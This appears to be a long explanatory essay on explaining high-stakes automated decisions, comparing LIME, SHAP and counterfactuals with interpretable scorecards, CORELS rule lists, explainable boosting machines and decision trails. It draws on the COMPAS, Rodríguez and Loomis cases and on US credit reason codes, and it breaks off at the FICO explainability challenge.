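# Self-explaining systems and decision trails as alternatives to post-hoc explanation of high-stakes automated decisions

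## Post-hoc explanation and the two alternatives to it

An automated decision is a decision about a person that is made by software, or by an employee or official relying on software's output. It is high-stakes when the outcome can seriously affect the person's money, liberty, health or work, as when a bank refuses a loan or an agency cuts someone's hours of home care. Most of the software used for these decisions contains a model, which is a mathematical function, usually fitted to past cases, that turns facts about the person ("features", such as income or age) into a score. A model is a black box if its function is too complicated for a person to follow or its owner keeps it secret.

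Three parties want reasons for an automated decision. The affected person wants to understand the outcome and perhaps challenge it. A regulator or court wants to establish whether anyone broke a rule. The operator, the organisation that runs the system, needs reasons to detect errors. According to a white paper on credit scoring from SAFE, a finance research institute in Frankfurt, a lender with an opaque score can hardly tell whether a particular score is wrong. An explanation that satisfies one party may be useless to another. Asghari, Birner and colleagues (2022) observed that the statements developers use to debug a model are less helpful to someone who needs to challenge a decision.

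The usual remedy is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains the black box's output afterwards. One alternative is a self-explaining system, built so that the reasons it gives are the steps it used to compute its output. The other is a decision trail, which records the inputs, software versions, intermediate steps, human actions and outcome as the decision is made.

In an invented case, a woman who earns £30,000 a year applies for a loan, and her credit file shows one missed payment. The bank's black-box model estimates her chance of repaying at 50%. The bank lends only at 70% or above, so it refuses her. Neither she nor the bank knows that the missed payment belongs to another person with the same name.

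### How the common methods work

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME requires only the ability to run the model, not access to its internals.

1. Make several thousand altered copies of the applicant's data, with some features changed.
2. Run every copy through the black box and note the score.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the real applicant: exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how fast the weight falls away.
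4. Fit a straight-line formula with only a few features to these scores, choosing the coefficients that make the weighted squared error smallest.
5. Present the coefficients as the explanation.

For the refused applicant, the result might be a large negative coefficient for the missed payment and a smaller one for her income. The formula has to match the black box only for inputs close to hers and may be badly wrong elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that if the black box is strongly non-linear even close to those inputs, there may be no faithful linear formula, though the software can measure and report the misfit.

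*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Suppose the average score across all applicants is 80% and the woman's score is 50%. SHAP attributes part of the 30-point gap to her income and the rest to her missed payment. If people with her income average 74%, revealing her income first lowers the score by 6 points, and revealing the missed payment then lowers it by another 24. In the other order, the missed payment lowers the score by 10 points, to 70%, and income lowers it by another 20. SHAP averages over all orders, which gives −13 points for income and −17 for the missed payment.

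For M features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

where S runs over every set of the other features and f(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive division has three properties at once: the shares add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so in practice software approximates, often by assuming that features vary independently of one another. Income and loan size plainly do not.

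The starting point for an explanation's comparison is also a choice. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) replaces the overall average with 50 applicants from a band near the pass mark. A broad sample from that band shows how a declined applicant differs from near-passing applicants in general, while a sample of those most similar to her shows what still separates her from near-passing applicants like her.

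A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the outcome to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the example of a person refused a loan on £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. To find such a statement, software holds the model fixed and searches for an altered applicant x′ that minimises

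λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the score she needed and d measures how far x′ lies from the real applicant x. It raises λ until the score comes close enough to the target. The authors recommend adding up the change in each feature, divided by how much that feature typically varies, because this tends to find answers that alter only one or two things. The refused applicant has at least two: an income of £45,000, or a file without the missed payment. Both are true statements about the model.

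### Why researchers doubt them

The methods often disagree about the same decision. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such disagreement in their work. They then compared six methods on four datasets. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants, than on a criminal-justice dataset with fewer features. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. When they showed practitioners conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses indicated that the practitioner either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. *XALIGN* (2026) found on credit data that LIME and one version of SHAP agreed on the direction of the effect of age, but another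 version of SHAP did not fully confirm it. All three agreed on loan duration and credit amount.

The explanations can disagree without any of them being false, because a local slope and an averaged contribution are different quantities. It would help to compare their faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason matches what produced the output, but tests of faithfulness can also disagree. One accepted test, sufficiency, keeps only the features an explanation names and checks whether the model's score stays about the same. Another, comprehensiveness, deletes those features and checks whether the score drops sharply. If a credit file contains two court judgments, either of which would be enough to reject the application, an explanation that names only one does well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria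 for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that these tests, and a third that compares predicted with actual changes in score, can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. They argue that whoever picks a test has to justify the choice by the explanation's purpose.

A dishonest operator can also design a model to mislead post-hoc explanation methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built a model on the German loan data that judged applicants by gender alone, then disguised it. LIME ranked a harmless feature, the loan rate as a share of income, as the top reason for 91% of the test applicants. SHAP ranked something other than gender first for 85%. The disguise works because both methods test the model on artificial applicants, which software can learn to tell from real ones. However, the version built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the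 original gender-only model in only 80% of real cases.

Defences have improved since that result. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack with a new test, AXE, which always scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones. But a survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), reports a proof that such deception remains possible even when outsiders can see the model's predictions, as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and does not inspect the model itself. The affected person is in a worse position than any auditor, because she cannot tell from one stated reason whether it is the real one. AlgorithmWatch reported in *“Explainable AI” doesn’t work for online services* that two French researchers, Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan, compared her to someone turned away by a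 nightclub bouncer who blames her shoes.

A provider can mislead people with counterfactuals without tampering with the model. Several valid counterfactuals usually exist, and *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes how easily a provider can pick one that leaves out a sensitive attribute. The bank in the example could truthfully tell the applicant that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan, without mentioning the missed payment, the one thing she could have disproved. Wachter and colleagues themselves gave a similar warning. They trained a network to predict law students' grades, and the counterfactuals for Black students included a change of race while those for white students did not. Race still affected the model, so the absence of an attribute from a counterfactual is not evidence that it played no part.

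### What an explanation can show about an error

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the applicant generally cannot use even an honest and faithful explanation to show that the refusal was wrong. They distinguish recourse, where a person accepts the decision and asks what to change, from contestability, where she holds that the decision was mistaken. In the sense most relevant here, a refusal is mistaken if the applicant's true chance of repaying, given her features, is above the bank's own threshold.

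Their example comes from the German loan data. A model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 Deutschmarks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME likewise gave the requested amount a positive weight. Asking for more money should not improve an applicant's chances, so these explanations reveal a mistake in how the model handles similar applications. They do not show whether the refusal was wrong, because the mistake may be the hypothetical approval at 1,382.

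The paper backs this with theorems and small counterexamples. In one, applicants have a single feature x between 0 and 1 that equals their true chance of repaying, and the bank lends when the model's score is above 0.5. The model wrongly doubles x for everyone below 0.5. The bank therefore correctly refuses an applicant at 0.2, who scores 0.4, but wrongly approves a similar applicant at 0.26, who scores 0.52. The refused applicant can truthfully complain that someone almost identical was approved, but still has no claim to a loan. The paper also proves similar limits for LIME and for Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the model's decision nearly always stays the same.

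They name three kinds of evidence that could overturn a refusal:

- **Conflicting models.** Many equally accurate models usually fit the same data. If 40 out of 100 would approve her and 60 would refuse, then whatever the right answer is, a model drawn at random from that group gets her case wrong at least 40% of the time.
- **Wrong inputs.** The bank held false information, and the corrected information reverses the result.
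- **Overlooked evidence.** A fact outside the model's features changes her true chance of repaying enough to matter.

To supply these, lenders would have to train extra models and let applicants try alternative inputs, which may expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an operator cannot support a challenge, automating the decision at all may be questionable.

The argument covers SHAP only in a footnote, and its loan illustration uses a deliberately overgrown decision tree with 68% accuracy on data where approving everybody would score 70%. Neither limitation affects the theorems. A more serious reservation is that explanations can lead people to the evidence that does count. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals partly as a guide for checking one's data, and a letter naming the missed payment would have led the applicant directly to the error. *Beyond Post-hoc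 Explanation* (2026) goes further than the German paper and argues that post-hoc methods cannot support a genuine challenge at all, because they have no formal relationship to the reasoning behind the output. That seems too strong, since a valid counterfactual is a true statement about what the model would do, even though it gives no information about whether the model's inputs and scores are correct.

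### Self-explaining systems

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP to explain complex models, wrote that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." Suppose the bank had used a scorecard. Every applicant starts with 50 points, an income of £30,000 adds 10, one missed payment takes off 20, and the pass mark is 60. The applicant has that income and one missed payment, so her total is 40. This calculation produces the decision, so it is a faithful explanation and no second model is needed to approximate it. She can also work out that she would have passed without the missed payment.

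*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to prefer this route. It shows that, without assumptions about the model, common explanations of single decisions add nothing to what the prediction already reveals. These explanations become informative when the model is known to be simple or stable, such as a decision tree with few levels. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that "provide their own explanations".

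A system can state its reason for a decision exactly, and the reason can still be a bad one. Freiesleben and colleagues also trained a three-level decision tree on the German data, and it reached 73% accuracy. Under an easily read rule, the tree refused one applicant for having a poor checking-account status and a loan longer than 31.5 months, although the data label that applicant a good credit risk.

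### Decision trails

A scorecard shows that a missed payment cost 20 points. It gives no hint of where the entry came from. For that the applicant needs the trail, which might run as follows:

- 9 March, 10:02. Application: income £30,000, as typed by the applicant.
- 10:02. Credit agency file: one missed payment, matched on name only.
- 10:03. Model version 4.2: score 50%. Pass mark 70%, set by the credit committee on 12 January.
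- 10:41. Refusal confirmed by a named loan officer.
- 10:45. Letter to the applicant, with its full text.

The second entry shows the weak match. Because the trail also records the model version, the bank can rerun version 4.2 without the missed payment. If the score is then 76%, the refusal was wrong by the bank's own standard, and nobody needs to understand the black box to establish this. Reviewability means that outsiders can check a process, including its human parts, from its records in this way.

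The operator usually keeps the trail and may have reasons to change it. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. Each entry typically includes a digital fingerprint computed from the previous entry, so altering an old entry invalidates every later fingerprint. The log does not protect against an entry that was false when recorded, like the missed payment.

### Explanation, justification, record and proof

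People often use these words interchangeably. An explanation gives the causes of the result. Here, her income and a missed payment brought the score to 50%. A justification gives reasons why the result was right, which here means defending the 70% threshold, the use of missed payments and the legality of both. Even a fully faithful explanation of a sexist rule does not justify the rule. Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that prevailing explanation methods often cannot support moral and legal judgments of this kind.

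A record is evidence of what happened and who did it. A proof that the rule was followed shows that the announced rule, applied to the recorded inputs, yields the recorded outcome. Re-running a logged model can provide such a proof. The bank can also use cryptography, publishing a fingerprint of its rule in advance and later proving that the same rule produced the score, without revealing the rule if necessary. Such a proof would succeed in the applicant's case even though the missed payment was someone else's, because the model treated that payment as designed.

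| Question about the refused loan | Post-hoc attribution (SHAP) | Self-explaining scorecard | Decision trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this result? | An estimate: income −13, missed payment −17 | The exact sum: 50 + 10 − 20 = 40, against a pass mark of 60 | The score and model version, without reasons |
| Was the input right? | The missed payment mattered; nothing on whether it was hers | The entry and its cost; nothing on whether it was hers | The source of the entry and the weak match |
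| Was the rule lawful? | At most a hint, which a disguised model can suppress | The whole rule, for a court to compare with the law | The rule's version and date, and data for wider tests |
| Who approved it? | Nothing | Nothing | The committee and the loan officer |

Lawfulness is the hardest of the four questions to settle from a single case. A scorecard that doesn't use gender may still disadvantage women through a feature that correlates with it. Wachter and colleagues judged that large-scale statistical analysis is likely to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions. This analysis requires the inputs and outcomes of many applications, as they were at the time, so a regulator can do it only if the bank kept them.

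## Predicting reoffending: COMPAS and a short rule list

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that scores how likely a person is to reoffend. American judges and parole boards consult its scores when deciding on bail, sentences and release. The company that sells it, equivant (formerly Northpointe), keeps the formula secret.

To produce a score, staff use the person's criminal file and an interview to fill in a questionnaire of more than 130 items. Some items cover the criminal record, and others cover matters such as how often the person has barely enough money to get by or whether a parent ever went to jail. A report for a sentencing court shows three bars, each on a scale from 1 to 10, for the risk of offending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. COMPAS is a black box only because the company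 keeps its formula secret. Rudin points out that, judging by the documentation, people could follow the formula if the company published it.

### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

Glenn Rodríguez was 16 when police arrested him for his part in an armed robbery that left a car dealership employee dead. By July 2016 he had spent about 26 years in prison in New York, the last ten without a disciplinary infraction. The parole board refused to release him that month, citing his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct". New York's version of COMPAS has a separate scale for behaviour in prison. *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), by the lawyer Rebecca Wexler, describes his case.

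On question 19 of the form, the evaluator records whether the person appears "to have notable disciplinary issues". Rodríguez knew that his evaluator had wrongly ticked yes, but without the formula he could not tell whether the error mattered. So he compared his results with those of other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Then staff reassessed another prisoner and changed only that answer, from yes to no, and the man's score fell from 8 to 1.

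Rodríguez had in effect assembled a counterfactual explanation by hand, and it convinced the official responsible. She wrote to him in September 2016 that the answer should be changed, but nobody produced a new score. In January 2017 the board released him anyway, with the old score still on file. Nobody can now tell whether a correct score would have freed him six months earlier. The secrecy made the error hard to prove, and even after he proved it, the score stayed uncorrected because no procedure required anyone to run the form again.

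New York's parole board was still using COMPAS in 2023. In an opinion piece for the *Times Union* that year, the law professor Martha Rayner criticised the lack of transparency (Fordham Law News, 2023).

### What State v. Loomis allowed

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The judge mentioned this when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that he could not test the accuracy of COMPAS because its formula was secret.

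In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the score and could bring other evidence that the score was wrong. Rodríguez's experience, which began the same month, shows how little these options may help. He found a false answer but still needed other prisoners' files to show that it made a difference.

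The ruling lets a judge consider COMPAS when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision, or setting the conditions of probation. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the score may not be the deciding factor on supervision. The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. These rules are hard to reconcile, since diverting a person from prison is a decision about whether to imprison him.

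Every presentence report containing a COMPAS score must now carry written warnings:

- The company has refused to disclose how the score weighs its factors.
- The score identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high-risk.
- Nobody had yet validated it on a Wisconsin population.
- Its designers intended it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

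The justices accepted the trial judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, which a defendant would find almost impossible to rebut. They also ruled that the score's use of gender was acceptable, although the two sides disagreed about how the formula used gender and neither could inspect it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". Her colleagues had turned down Northpointe's offer of a brief about the tool.

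### A rule list for the same task

Whether courts need a secret formula depends on how well an open one predicts reoffending. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, using records from Broward County, Florida. The records came from *Machine Bias* by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. They cover people whom the county scored before trial in 2013 and 2014, and show whether each faced a new criminal charge within two years.

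The researchers' program, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), produces a rule list, a series of if-then statements in which the first one that fits a person decides the prediction. The published list for reoffending reads:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
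4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

(Elsewhere the paper gives the age band in the second rule as 21 to 22.)

A hypothetical defendant, a 22-year-old man with two prior offences, is too old for the first rule but fits the second, so the list predicts a new charge and the later rules don't apply. He can also see that with one prior offence, or at the age of 24, he would have reached the last line and received a different prediction. If one of the two offences on his file belongs to somebody else, he can prove immediately that the error matters, something that took Rodríguez months.

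### How CORELS finds the list

People could guess at such a list, and older programs build one by adding whichever rule helps most at each step. Neither approach shows whether a better list exists. CORELS searches as follows.

1. **Conditions.** The program starts from 13 yes-or-no facts about each person and combines them into about 122 conditions with at most two parts, such as "male and aged 18 to 20".
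2. **Objective.** It gives each list d a score to minimise, R(d) = error(d) + λK, where error(d) is the share of people the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules before the final "otherwise", and λ is a penalty per rule. With λ = 0.005, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point, or about 31 of the 6,217 people in each training set.
3. **Growth.** Beginning with an empty list, it adds conditions one at a time. Each rule predicts whatever happened to most of the people it catches.
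4. **Main bound.** For every partial list it computes b = (share of people its rules already get wrong) + λK. Adding rules at the end cannot undo earlier mistakes, so no extension can score below b. If b is no better than the best complete list found so far, CORELS discards the partial list and everything that begins with it.
5. **Further bounds.** It also discards any list with a rule that catches too few people to repay the penalty. When two partial lists contain the same conditions in a different order, it keeps only the better one. Finally, it counts unavoidable mistakes: if ten people have identical recorded facts and four of them reoffended, every possible list gets at least four wrong.
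6. **Certificate.** When no partial lists remain, the program has either scored or ruled out every list, so the best one found is optimal.

Suppose the best list so far has three rules and an error of 33%, for a score of 0.33 + 0.015 = 0.345. A partial list with four rules that already misclassifies 33% of people has b = 0.33 + 0.02 = 0.35. Because this is higher than 0.345, CORELS can drop the partial list, along with the millions of longer lists that start the same way, without examining those longer lists.

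With this pruning, CORELS examined 28 million partial lists on the Florida data in about 36 seconds on a laptop. The researchers estimated that checking every list of up to ten rules would take 21 million years. The count of unavoidable mistakes mattered most here, and without it the program ran out of memory before finishing. CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and spent the remaining time proving that no other list was better.

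The certificate shows that the list is optimal only among lists built from those 122 or so conditions and scored with that penalty on the training data. Another kind of model, or one that uses other facts about the person, might be better. The certificate also doesn't guarantee how well the list will perform on new defendants.

### Accuracy beside COMPAS

To estimate that performance, Angelino and colleagues divided the records into ten parts and repeatedly learned a list from nine of them and tested it on the tenth. On average, the lists made correct predictions for 66.5% of people, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS when scores of 5 or more counted as a prediction of reoffending. The difference is well within the variation between the ten tests. Since 46% of the people in the data reoffended, predicting "no new charge" for everybody would be correct 54% of the time, so both methods improve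 only modestly on that baseline.

A still shorter list that leaves out sex did about as well. It predicts a new charge for anyone with more than three prior offences and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Dressel and Farid later matched COMPAS with a different kind of model that used only age and prior convictions. Abrahamson had already cited a study in her Loomis opinion in which four facts about a person predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did.

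The comparison is somewhat unfair to COMPAS, because splitting its ten-point scale in two discards the difference between a 5 and a 10, which a judge might want to know. It also covers only one county. Still, it leaves little reason to think that using 130-odd answers, or keeping secret how COMPAS combines them, gives the courts more accurate predictions.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

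Rudin, who helped develop CORELS, used results like these to make a general argument in 2019. She considers a rule that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The argument has six premises, some much stronger than others.

Rudin denies that a model must be opaque to be accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and criminal record. The comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence for this, because COMPAS is secret but apparently not complicated. The same Florida tests provide better evidence, since CORELS did as well in them as random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote) and several other standard methods. Rudin explains such results with a theory, which she does not claim to have proved, that the more models of nearly equal accuracy the data allow, the more likely it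 is that one of them is simple. A sceptic can answer that reoffending is so hard to predict from these records that every method is limited to the same low accuracy, which implies nothing about other fields. This objection does not refute Rudin's rule, which applies only where an equally good interpretable model exists. Somebody still has to look for one, and her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how well interpretable models do on the task.

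Such a duty would be useful now. Michigan planned to begin testing a new system for classifying prisoners on 1 December 2026, and officials expect it to predict violence about 30% more accurately. The public announcement does not explain how they calculated that figure, according to *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026).

Rudin's best-known premise is that an explanation of a black box cannot be perfectly faithful. If it were, "the explanation would equal the original model", and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person cannot tell. Even an explanation that matches every output may reach those outputs for different reasons. Rudin thinks ProPublica overlooked this when it fitted its own formula, which included race, to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended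 on race. She argues it is quite possible that COMPAS does not use race itself and that the apparent effect comes from race's correlation with age and criminal history.

This premise holds for explanations that try to imitate the whole model, but not for counterfactuals. "With a no on question 19, your score would be 1" can be perfectly accurate without copying COMPAS, and Rodríguez needed that sentence. Rudin replies that counterfactuals are generally not enough, partly because the smallest relevant change may differ from person to person and partly because they don't help a judge weigh facts outside the model. Those are good reasons to want more than a counterfactual, but they don't make the counterfactual unfaithful.

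She adds that even a correct explanation may leave out too much to be useful. In her example from image recognition, a map of the regions a network relied on looked almost the same whether the proposed label was "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". The map does not show what the network did with those regions, whereas the rule list gives the whole calculation, though not the reason why having four prior offences should matter.

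Rudin's fourth premise is about facts that the model leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges do not know this. The company could tell them by publishing the list of inputs, while keeping the formula secret. Judges would then know which facts to add, but not how much weight to give them. For instance, a judge who treats a defendant's youth as an additional risk may be counting it twice, and would need to see the formula to know how heavily the score already weighs age.

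The fifth premise is that complicated models make clerical errors more likely. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being entered wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three answers. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker acknowledge that mistakes have also affected transparent scores, in at least one case leading to the release of a man who committed a murder while on bail. They argue that errors are much easier to find in a simple model.

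Finally, Rudin argues that the market rewards secrecy. A company can charge for each use of a secret formula but hardly for three lines that anybody can copy, and it does not suffer when a wrong score keeps a prisoner in jail. Evidence from a neighbouring field suggests that firms would still develop such tools without trade secrets, though defenders of trade secrets say they would stop. The Washington Monthly article describes STRmix, a program for analysing DNA evidence, whose developer lets defendants examine the source code under a confidentiality order and claims 54% of the American market. A published list based on age and criminal record would also be hard to game, which is another worry about disclosure, because a defendant can improve his result only by growing older or ceasing to offend.

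Together, the premises make a strong case against COMPAS, though mostly because it is secret and no more accurate than a short rule list. The case is weaker against a complicated model that is open to inspection and predicts better than such a list.

### Hybrid models and who gets a rule

Some researchers have tried to avoid choosing between the two with a hybrid interpretable model, which applies a short rule list to the people it fits and sends everyone else to a black box. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example trained on the Florida data. It predicts no reoffending for people aged 30 or over with no prior crimes, reoffending for those aged 24 to 30 with more than five prior crimes, and no reoffending for those aged 30 or over with one to three. A random forest makes the predictions for everyone else. No rule covers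 people under 24, so the invented 22-year-old and everyone else that young get a prediction without a reason.

To measure how common such gaps are, the researchers calculated the share of each group that receives a rule and took the difference between the highest and lowest shares. They tested four ways of building hybrids on three datasets, retraining each configuration on 1,000 resamples of the data and keeping the models that were nearly as accurate as a reference model. In several settings the gap approached 100 percentage points, meaning nearly everyone in one group got a rule and nearly everyone in another got the black box. Gaps tended to be largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of people. With one method on the Florida data, African-American defendants generally received a rule less often than other defendants.

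Models of almost equal accuracy often differed in which individuals got a rule, so a defendant may also go without a reason only because of which records happened to be in the training sample.

The gap between groups is fairly easy to reduce. The researchers changed two of the methods so that the search rejects any list whose gap exceeds a set limit, such as five percentage points. The gap on new data shrank considerably, with little loss of accuracy and few extra rules. The arbitrariness for individuals stayed about the same.

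Only defendants who get a rule can check the reasoning behind their prediction. They do not necessarily get a better outcome, since the rule may predict that they will reoffend. It is also doubtful that the black-box half is worth having on the Florida data, where complete rule lists matched random forests.

### What a defendant can learn from the list

A defendant assessed with the CORELS list can verify two or three facts, identify the rule that decided his case and show whether an error changed the result. He can also see that the first rule treats men and women differently, which the parties in Loomis could only speculate about, and that the list leaves out everything he has done to reform. Louisiana's parole tool also leaves out efforts to reform. ProPublica reported in 2025 that it counts only factors a prisoner cannot change, so one applicant, Calvin Alexander, did not improve his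 score by taking anger management classes, learning a trade and getting drug treatment.

The rule list explains a prediction, not the decision that follows. A 2023 Vera Institute of Justice report reviewed transcripts of 168 parole hearings and found that most people denied parole had low COMPAS scores, according to *Prisons block artificial intelligence use for parole suitability* in San Quentin News. No formula for the score would have revealed the board's reasons for denying them parole.

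The list also doesn't show whether its data measure crime fairly. Like COMPAS, it wrongly predicts reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and wrongly predicts no reoffending more often for white defendants. Angelino and colleagues suggest this may be because Black defendants in the data tend to be younger and have more past crimes on record (4.4 on average, against 2.6 for white defendants), an explanation anyone can read off the rules. But a record reflects what police and prosecutors did as well as what the person did. Suppose that 40% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence within two years, and that police catch three quarters of the offenders in one and half in the other. The data will show reoffending rates of 30% and 20%. People in the first neighbourhood will also accumulate longer records, so the list will rate them as riskier, and these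 ratings will look accurate when tested because the test data depend on the same police.

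## Credit scoring: additive models and the reasons lenders must give

Lenders, like courts, predict what a person will do from a table of recorded facts. They have far more records than one Florida county and lose money on bad predictions, so a three-line rule list is usually too coarse for them, and many use a scorecard instead. American law also requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse someone credit, and the official methods for choosing those reasons assume that the score is a sum of points.

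### One curve for each input

A scorecard is a simple kind of additive model, which predicts an outcome y from inputs x₁ to xₖ by the formula

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ).

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, in this case the chance p that the applicant repays, and b is a baseline that is the same for everyone. Each f is a curve showing how much one input adds or subtracts at each of its values. The function g converts p to a scale suitable for adding. For yes-or-no outcomes this is usually the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, whereas a sum of raw probabilities could exceed 100%.

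If every curve is a straight line, the model is a logistic regression. Straight lines often fit badly. For example, the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, which a straight line cannot show. The statisticians Hastie and Tibshirani introduced models with free curves in the 1980s. Each curve still depends on only one input, so a person can draw it on paper and read off what that input contributed.

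The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, is a modern version. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe how it learns the curves:

1. The program starts with a baseline and a flat curve for every input.
2. It takes one input, say income, and fits a small decision tree to the errors the model still makes, using income alone. It adds a fraction of the result to the income curve.
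3. It does the same for the next input. After the last one it returns to the first, and it continues in this way for many rounds.
4. It searches for pairs of inputs whose joint effect the separate curves miss, and adds a term f(xᵢ, xⱼ) for each pair it selects.
5. It repeats the procedure on different samples of the data and averages the resulting curves, which makes them more stable.
6. It stores every curve as a lookup table. To score an applicant, software looks up one number for each input or pair and adds the numbers.

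Fitting the curves in turns helps when inputs are correlated, as income and loan size are. A program that finished the income curve before starting the loan size curve would attribute the effects of both to income.

Adding terms for pairs of inputs improves accuracy but makes the model harder to explain. If a high card balance lowers the score more for applicants with low incomes, some of the lost points come from the combination of balance and income, and the lender has to name both or divide the points between them by some convention.

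### From points to a refusal and its reasons

A lender can turn the curves into points by rescaling them. If it wants every 20 points to double the odds of repayment, then points = A + B × log-odds, where B = 20 / ln 2, or about 28.9. The lender chooses A to put the pass mark at a convenient number.

A hypothetical American lender sets its pass mark at 200 points, where the odds of repayment are 20 to 1, and every 20 points doubles the odds. The lender refuses an applicant who scores 175. Her odds are 20 × 2^(−25/20), or about 8.4 to 1, which gives her an 89% chance of repaying, compared with 95% at the pass mark.

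To find the reasons for a refusal, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the federal rule about refusals, accepts either the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark or the average for all applicants. The factors on which she falls furthest below the average become the reasons, which the industry calls reason codes.

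| Input | Her record | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Share of card limit in use | 85% | 15 | 35 | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Missed payments in two years | One | 20 | 35 | 15 | 50 | 30 |
| Credit applications in six months | Four | 20 | 28 | 8 | 30 | 10 |
| Age of oldest account | Two years | 25 | 30 | 5 | 33 | 8 |
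| Income | $90,000 | 45 | 25 | −20 | 30 | −15 |
| Total | | 175 | 203 | 28 | 233 | 58 |

Her main reason is the card balance when she is compared with applicants near the pass mark, but the missed payment when she is compared with all applicants. Both rankings follow exactly from the same scorecard, so even a self-explaining system leaves the lender to choose which reason to put first.

She also can't tell from the reasons what would have reversed the decision. Suppose the scorecard gives 55 points for no missed payments and 45 for using less than 30% of the card limit. Either change alone would have taken her past 200. If credit applications earn at most 35 points, correcting that factor alone would have brought her only to 190. From a notice listing all four shortfalls, she could not tell which two could each have changed the result on its own unless the notice also gave the points.

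For a purely additive score, SHAP gives the same answer as the comparison with all applicants, provided it treats the inputs as independent. Each input contributes its points minus the average points for that input, whatever order the inputs are revealed in, so averaging over the orders changes nothing. In a black box, the average over orders may not match any step in the model's calculation. The CFPB's commentary accepts other methods whose results are "substantially similar" to its two comparisons, but a black box has no points per factor with which to make those comparisons.

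### Duke's entry in the FICO challenge

FICO, the American credit-scoring company, ran an Explainable Machine Learning Challenge in 2018 with Google and academics from several universities. According to insideARM, a trade publication, the organisers asked teams to build a black-box model with a real credit dataset from FICO and then explain it.

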